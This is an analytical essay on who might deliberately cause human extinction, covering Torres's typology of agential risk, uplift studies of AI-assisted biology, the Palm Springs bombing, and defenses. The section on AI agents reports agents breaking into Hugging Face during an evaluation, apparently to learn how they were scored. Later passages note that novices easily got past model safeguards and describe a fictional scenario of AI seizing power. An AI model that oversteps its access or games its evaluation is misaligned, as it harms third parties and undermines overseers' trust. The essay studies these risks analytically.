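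| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, one strong actor | Expected successes, 10,000 weak actors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 24 |

Removing five steps makes the strong actor less than twice as likely to succeed, but it multiplies the weak actors' expected successes by about 400. Sandberg and Nelson reached the same general conclusion. With many steps, the culprit would probably be a powerful actor, but weaker actors can quickly overtake the powerful as the number of steps falls. (Whether AI reduces the number or difficulty of the steps is therefore an important question.)

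Sandberg and Nelson also found that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits an actor most. Suppose a weak actor has only a one-in-100,000 chance of completing one of the five steps, while the strong actor has an even chance. The expected number of successes falls from 24 to less than 0.001 for the weak actors, but only from 0.59 to 0.33 for the strong actor.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that such a step exists. Whether a new organism will spread depends mostly on its environment, which is far more complex than the organism, so nobody can predict the spread from the organism's design alone. Montague concludes that only a well-funded actor who set out to do harm could create a new organism capable of global catastrophe. This strengthens the case made by Sandberg and Nelson, who thought a powerful culprit more likely.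 Montague, however, presents his argument as a challenge to them and describes them as blaming the many weak actors for most of the danger.

If Montague is right, his argument also undermines Torres's belief that accidents are the greater threat, at least for newly designed organisms. But his argument is theoretical, because he thinks good data are lacking, and accidents can also involve existing organisms. The 1977 influenza strain was decades old and still caused a pandemic.

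Motives still matter, because the model and the example both assume actors who already intend to attack. Torres argued that states almost never want human extinction. If the strong actor in the example had only a 1 percent chance of wanting to try, its expected successes over ten steps would fall to 0.0035, well below the weak actors' 0.06. It is also hard to believe that 10,000 people would try to end the world. If only 100 of them did, their expected successes over five steps would be 0.24, and a strong actor certain to try would again be the greater danger. The comparison depends on how many actors of each kind are willing to attack, which Torres identifies as important in the typology but does not estimate.

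### Institutions and leaders

Luke Kemp, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thinks the search for people who want to destroy the world is misdirected. In "Agents of Doom," a 2021 article for BBC Future, he traced nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to the same source, which the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk gives as "secretive, unchecked, power."

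In an interview reproduced in the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, Kemp blames the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry for the risk of catastrophe, not human nature or humanity as a whole. He calls these institutions "psychopathic," but his argument does not require them to want a catastrophe. A company can increase the risk just by pursuing profit while other people bear the danger.

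Torres's 2016 framework hardly covers such a company. Torres classed climate change as a by-product of industrial civilization rather than an agential risk, which excludes oil companies almost by definition. The doomsday button has a similar limitation, because Torres asks who would press it and assumes that somebody has built it. Kemp's approach focuses on the builders, and if they stopped, nobody else would have a button to press. But the institution most responsible for a weapon is not always the most likely to use it. For example, a government laboratory might create a pathogen that only a disturbed employee would release.

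Torres accepted much of this in the 2023 chapter that sorted agents by their goals. They treated Kemp's question of who would be most responsible if a catastrophe had happened as different from their own, and proposed integrating the two approaches because humanity must deal with both dangers. This is sensible, but it leaves open how to divide attention between the two dangers. Sandberg and Nelson's model could help with that, since it implies that powerful institutions deserve more attention while the chain of steps is long.

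In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann connect individuals with institutions more directly by focusing on leaders who score high in narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and sadism. Hitler and Stalin did enormous harm because they combined personal malevolence with the power of a state. Althaus and Baumann therefore want better ways to detect these traits and to keep people who have them out of power.

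Their category cuts across Torres's types, because a malevolent person might lead a rogue state, a religious movement or a company. It matters most for stagnation, since a tyrant usually wants living subjects. Kallenborn and Ackerman similarly write that if a permanent worldwide dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe, the possible culprits include anyone who wants to rule the world, even "an erratic tech billionaire." Such a person might start a devastating war to take control afterward, but would have no reason to let an asteroid destroy the Earth.

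Weak and powerful actors can also cause a catastrophe together. A terrorist attack might lead a frightened government to adopt total surveillance, which a later ruler could use to make a dictatorship permanent. Kallenborn and Ackerman also describe a more direct route, in which aspiring dictators use an attack as an excuse to take away civil liberties, as the Nazis did after the Reichstag fire of 1933. Either way, the terrorists would need little skill and might strongly oppose the resulting regime.

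### Whether the typology is itself a hazard

Turchin put existential risk researchers on his map partly because they might inspire terrorists by describing new dangers. Torres took up this kind of worry in 2018 in *Agential risks and information hazards*, asking in the subtitle whether the topic is "unavoidable but dangerous." Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it.

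The danger of publishing something depends partly on who might misuse it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* explains that publicizing an easily discovered fact does little harm if the likely misusers are few and sophisticated, because they probably know it already, but may be risky if they are numerous and unskilled. By this standard, most of Torres's typology seems fairly safe to publish, since it describes what people have wanted and gives them no new ability to achieve it. The passages that match particular goals with suitable weapons need more care.

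### The 2016 forecast

In August 2016 Torres predicted that the threat from ecoterrorism and apocalyptic terrorism would increase "nontrivially in the coming decades." Worsening environmental damage would push some activists toward violence and cause social crises in which apocalyptic movements grow. Torres cited research linking climate change to the Syrian drought of 2007–2010 and to the civil war in which the Islamic State grew strong. World population growth would also increase the number of extremists, even if their share of the population stayed the same.

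The Global Terrorism Index, which Torres had cited as evidence that religious extremism was the main driver of terrorism, now gives the forecast little support. The Institute for Economics & Peace found that deaths from terrorism peaked at 10,882 in 2015, the year before Torres made the forecast, and had fallen to 5,582 in 2025, the lowest figure since its data began in 2007. The Islamic State, Torres's leading contemporary example of an apocalyptic group, was still the deadliest terrorist organization, but the number of countries in which it was active fell from 22 to 15 in one year.

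These figures are only a rough test because they cover all terrorism. In 2025, 99 percent of the deaths occurred in countries affected by conflict, so the figures depend more on the course of wars than on the popularity of apocalyptic beliefs. Counting apocalyptic attacks separately would require an agreed definition, and Meggitt found that researchers do not have one. The institute also expects terrorism to rise again, mainly because of new fighting in Iran and between Pakistan and Afghanistan.

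In the West, deaths from terrorism rose by 280 percent in 2025, to 57. The attacks that the institute singles out were religious or political, not environmental. In one of them, two jihadists killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in Australia. Attacks in the European Union fell from 58 in 2024 to 45 in 2025, according to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2025* (2025) and *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026). Jihadists were responsible for 24 of the attacks in 2025. Europol has no separate category for environmental terrorism, so its totals don't show whether ecoterrorism has grown.

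Torres gave no numbers and allowed several decades, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. But these figures show no sign of the predicted increase after almost ten years. They are also weak evidence about the danger that most concerned Torres, because a single attempt to kill everyone would matter more than any trend in ordinary attacks.

Torres also expected more idiosyncratic actors, and recent events fit that prediction better. Europol describes "nihilistic violent extremism" as increasingly visible in 2025. It grows out of online communities that glorify violence without a coherent ideology, and some members hope to hasten the collapse of society. Europol gives no count of them, and it says that many people in one of the main networks want status and recognition. Human extinction would leave nobody to provide either, as it would have for the Columbine killers.

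## What the typology says about the misuse of AI

In August 2016, Torres classified narrow AI as a tool and AI with at least human-level intelligence as an agent. Most research on AI misuse treats AI as a tool and measures how much it could help people do harm. But developers now sell AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, and these are hard to classify as either tools or agents in Torres's sense.

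### Tools that choose their own actions

Torres's paper contains two tests of agency: the ability to choose one's own actions and, for an AI, human-level intelligence. The AI agents of 2026 meet the first test, because the user sets a goal and the system chooses the steps. They don't clearly meet the second, since a system may outperform experts at one task and fail at another that most people find easy.

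In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found that the AI agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. It is hard to say whether they were OpenAI's tools or agents in Torres's sense, because OpenAI set the task but they chose the break-in themselves. The distinction between terror and error is just as hard to apply, because the AI agents acted deliberately but for OpenAI the break-in was an accident. It hardly seems relevant whether the AI agents were suicidal or omnicidal.

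It would help to ask separately who chose the goal and who chose the means. The typology can still describe a terrorist who gives an AI agent a murderous goal. But if the agent chooses harmful means to pursue a harmless goal, the user's motives explain very little, and the system's training and supervision matter more.

AI agents could also take the place of accomplices. Kallenborn and Ackerman thought destroying the world would probably take a group, and that few people would join one with that aim. An AI agent could do some of the group's work without sharing its ideology. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, AI agents can increasingly carry out some biological design work by themselves, which lets a wider range of people use specialized tools. However, developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so an AI agent, like a human accomplice,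 might refuse to continue.

### Evidence of uplift

Real groups that want to destroy humanity, such as the Gaia Liberation Front, have so far lacked the means, unlike the people in Torres's thought experiment about a doomsday button. Access to an AI system could begin to change this by increasing a person's ability to do harm, an effect called uplift.

The best evidence comes from biology, where two studies published in February 2026 seem at first to disagree. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments difficult problems to solve on a computer. Some could use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and others had only the internet. The problems came from eight sets of questions and exercises, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

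The novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. On three of the four question sets that experts had also answered, they beat the experts, who had the internet but no LLMs. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have made the novices look better by comparison. LLMs working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't using them as well as they could have. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards.

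Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this kind of help is also useful in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and LLMs with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on a series of tasks that together model the making of a virus.

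Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The LLM group did somewhat better on individual tasks, especially growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent of the others. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Sandberg and Nelson's model would predict roughly this pattern, since the hardest steps limit an actor most.

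The two studies are compatible, because knowing what to do in a laboratory is easier to acquire than the skill to do it. Biologists call this skill "tacit knowledge," and many have counted on the need for it to keep amateurs from making weapons. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans offered a less comforting explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). They examined the participants' conversations and found that the LLMs had often given wrong advice. A 2026 model gave the right advice where the earlier ones had failed. If bad advice was one of the main obstacles, the result may reflect the limits of the mid-2025 models more than the difficulty of laboratory work.

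Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. All of these researchers except Hong's group have ties to SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, but their argument doesn't depend on trusting SecureBio, since Hong and colleagues also found that models often gave incorrect answers. The laboratory trial still needs to be repeated with current models. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish.

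### Which actors the evidence assumes

Both studies define their participants by what they know, which is the right way to measure ability. The participants were students, paid staff and other volunteers, and as far as anyone knows, none of them wanted to hurt people. The studies therefore leave open whether someone with a real motive would be more persistent than a volunteer or too disturbed to finish the work.

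AI developers also sort people by skill and resources. Anthropic tested whether its models helped novices plan to acquire biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues report that the results contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's 2025 policy required these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, and set a higher threshold for models that could substantially help state programs. OpenAI's 2025 framework had one threshold for helping novices create known threats and a higher one for helping experts create new threats.

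The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also emphasizes novices. It notes several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

None of these thresholds depends on why someone wants a weapon, which is usually sensible because a pathogen is equally dangerous whether an ecoterrorist or a religious terrorist releases it. But someone who wants to kill thousands could use a known pathogen, while someone who wants to kill everyone would probably need a new one. Montague argues that only a well-funded actor could create it. If he is right, AI help for novices mainly increases the risk of terrible attacks that humanity would survive, while help for experts and states adds more to the risk of extinction. GovAI warns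 that AI agents already let experts test far more designs than before.

Uplift is also only one part of risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future version of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Both numbers could be true if novices accounted for a quarter of the original risk and the risk from them grew fivefold, since the total would then be 0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2 times as large. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, but any such estimate depends on an assumption about how many people would try. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines the gap between current tests and estimates of real-world danger. Torres's typology addresses part of that gap but supplies no numbers.

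### The Palm Springs bombing

On May 17, 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, blew up his car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He killed himself, injured four people and destroyed much of the clinic. The Intercept (2025) reported that no embryos were damaged, because the clinic stored them elsewhere.

Bartkus's beliefs were close to those Torres later classed under "misguided moral actors." Pozzoli (2025), in *Murder of the Universe?*, separates three ideas that Bartkus mixed together. Anti-natalism holds that having children is wrong because it increases suffering. Pro-mortalism holds that it is better to stop existing, but Pozzoli defines it as opposed to harming others. Efilism, from "life" spelled backward, holds that exterminating all conscious beings is desirable. Bartkus called himself a pro-mortalist, but he hoped people would accept efilism and then begin "sterilizing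 this planet of the disease of life." His website also praised negative utilitarianism, according to a Los Angeles Times report quoted by the blog Althouse (2025).

An AI chatbot played some part in his preparations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* summarizes an FBI affidavit. The affidavit cites records from an AI chat application showing that in January, almost four months before the attack, Bartkus researched how to make powerful explosions. The summary does not include the chatbot's answers, so it does not establish that he learned anything he could not have found with a search engine. The AI Incident Database's *Daniel Park* says that Bartkus and his alleged supplier, Daniel Park, both reportedly used the chatbot, which it does not name, but the Justice Department attributes the research only to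 Bartkus.

Human help is easier to identify. Prosecutors alleged that Park, who shared Bartkus's views, sent him large quantities of explosive ingredients and stayed at his house for two weeks, where the two "ran experiments" in a garage. Park died in custody that June, so no court tested the charges. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the FBI also said that Bartkus had access to many commercially available chemicals. With materials, time to experiment and a willing accomplice, he may have had little need for a chatbot.

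Bartkus is still one of the closest matches for Torres's conditions. He was suicidal, and his writings called for the end of all life. He also tried to livestream the attack and said its aim was "to get people's attention." Unlike the Columbine killers, he wanted attention partly to win converts who would help bring about extinction, so his desire for attention was consistent with his desire for extinction.

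But the attack was far from omnicide. Bartkus chose the clinic as a symbol of reproduction and killed only himself. Car bombs could not cause human extinction, however many people built them. His case shows that someone with an omnicidal ideology may be willing to kill for it, which Torres's 2016 examples mostly did not show. It gives no reason to think that an AI system could have enabled him to do more than a bombing.

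In *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, published in Truthdig the month after the attack, Torres wrote that efilists would without hesitation press a "big red button" to erase the world, and put their number at perhaps a few hundred. If that is right, it partly answers the question of who would press the doomsday button, and the number is small but well above zero. But talk about an imaginary button is weak evidence that someone would act. Pozzoli notes that not all efilists see themselves as violent, and their forum on Reddit banned violent speech, perhaps partly to satisfy the site's own rules.

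### Sorting catastrophes by who intends them

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) start from a catastrophe and classify it by who, if anyone, intended to kill. They use "omnicide" for any event that kills all or almost all humans, including an accident. Their categories are unintentional omnicide and omnicide intended by a state, an institution, individuals or an AI. They illustrate each category with a fictional scenario.

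| Who intends to kill | Scenario | Closest match in Torres's work |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots take over the economy and the farmland, and people starve | Error, though no single mistake causes it |
| States | Automated border defenses escalate into a world war | A state that causes extinction by misjudging an attack |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and uses its vaccine to bargain | None in 2016 |
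| Individuals | Small groups rehearse the end of the world in AI simulations, then carry it out | Ecoterrorists, idiosyncratic actors and misguided moral actors |
| AI | AI systems seize power and later use people as raw material | Superintelligence |

These categories cover every possible case, which Torres never claimed for the 2016 list. They also include companies, which Torres's list leaves out, a gap that Turchin and Kemp made noticeable. However, Critch and Tsimerman use "intentional" in a much weaker sense. They count an omnicide as intentional if someone meant to kill only some people but almost everyone died, by analogy with the legal rule that a murderer who hits the wrong victim is still a murderer. States can therefore commit intentional omnicide in their taxonomy, although Torres thought states would almost never want human extinction. Both views of states are correct, because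 Torres is describing what states want while Critch and Tsimerman are considering what their violence might lead to.

Only the scenario about individuals includes motives. Some people want to punish humanity for its crimes, including environmental damage, some want to end suffering, and some want to feel powerful. The first two motives match those of ecoterrorists and negative utilitarians. A fourth group wants to give AI a "fresh start" without humans, a motive that none of Torres's lists includes. Religious motives, which take up much of Torres's typology, are missing, and so is stagnation. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out extinction through infertility, so their scheme would not cover James Lee's imagined sterilization button.

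In the story, the individuals succeed because they can practice. A plan to kill everyone would normally have many points of failure, but the attackers and their AI systems find and fix them in simulated worlds. The biology trials don't measure this kind of uplift, because it improves the planning of an entire attack. The story is fiction, and Critch and Tsimerman assign no probabilities to any of the scenarios.

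### Pro-extinctionism

In 2025 Torres took up the more philosophical question of why it would be bad if a superintelligence killed everyone. They sorted the answers into three groups. "Equivalence views" hold that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in dying out. "Further-loss views" add that humanity's absence afterward would also be bad, for example because there would be no more art or science. "Pro-extinctionist views" hold that this absence would be better than humanity's continued existence.

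Torres favors an equivalence view, with some qualifications. In 2016 they agreed with the experts who called superintelligence the greatest long-term threat to human survival, but they later said they were skeptical of the arguments that it will kill everyone.

Most pro-extinctionists still think it would be wrong to kill people, and they want humanity to die out by choosing not to have children. The Gaia Liberation Front is one of the few exceptions. So believing that the world would be better without people doesn't reliably indicate that someone is omnicidal, and a security agency that treated every pro-extinctionist as a potential terrorist would mostly be watching peaceful people. Torres did not connect the three views to agential risk, although the third could have helped refine the category of misguided moral actors.

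The Truthdig article comes closer to making that connection. Torres distinguishes "terminal" extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears forever, from "final" extinction, in which it disappears without leaving successors such as intelligent machines. Efilists want final extinction. Torres argues that many influential people in Silicon Valley would welcome, or at least not mind, terminal extinction as long as posthumans replaced us. For example, the philosopher Derek Shiller has argued that humanity should engineer its own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives can use the planet's resources. Because people with such views have "enormous power to shape the future," Torres considers them a far greater threat than lone attackers like Bartkus.

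This extends Torres's turn against the posthuman ideal and brings them closer to Kemp's emphasis on powerful institutions. But the argument groups together people with very different views. Shiller openly recommends human extinction, while the philosopher Toby Ord, another of Torres's examples, has written only that humanity might be transformed into something beyond its present form. Torres replies that posthumans would have little reason to keep us alive, so indifference to our extinction would have the same result as approval of it. But this prediction about posthumans does not show that Ord wants anyone to die, and by Torres's own definition he is not omnicidal.

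### Screening, limits and defenses

If motives matter, AI companies might try to refuse service to people with dangerous ones, but such people are extremely rare. Suppose an AI service has a billion users, 300 of whom want to destroy humanity, and a screening system flags 99 percent of those 300 and 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 297 dangerous people and about a million harmless ones, so fewer than one flagged user in 3,000 would be dangerous.

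Screening would be more useful if it looked at requests first. Suppose only 10,000 users ask for dangerous biological help, including all 300 who mean harm. Even if the system wrongly flagged 10 percent of the others, because real biologists ask similar questions, it would flag 970 harmless people along with 297 of the 300. Almost a quarter of the 1,267 flags would be correct, and people could review that many cases. These numbers are invented, however, and a careful attacker would hide their purpose. Bartkus discussed his ideology openly online, but a chatbot company that saw only his questions about explosions might have had no way to know about it.

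If companies limit dangerous capabilities for everyone, they don't have to guess users' motives, and they also reduce the risk of accidents. But the limits hinder legitimate researchers unless companies give wider access to people whose identity and work they have checked. The limits also have to be hard to bypass, and the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study got past the safeguards of 2025 without much trouble.

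Motives are more useful for choosing between prevention and deterrence. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarizes a policy analysis that concludes governments may be able to stop a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but must mostly deter states. Torres's first condition helps explain the difference. A state wants to survive, so the threat of retaliation can restrain it, but someone like Bartkus has already accepted death. Controls on materials may matter more than controls on chatbots in such a case, since Bartkus's alleged supplier provided materials that no AI system could.

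The analysis recommends nine layers of defense, because no single one would stop every attacker. Some defenses work without anyone knowing who the attacker is. Vaccines and early detection of outbreaks would help against terrorists, careless laboratories and natural pandemics. They would offer much less protection from an AI agent that pursued its goal by other means. The most direct defense against such an agent is to limit which systems it can reach and to watch what it does.
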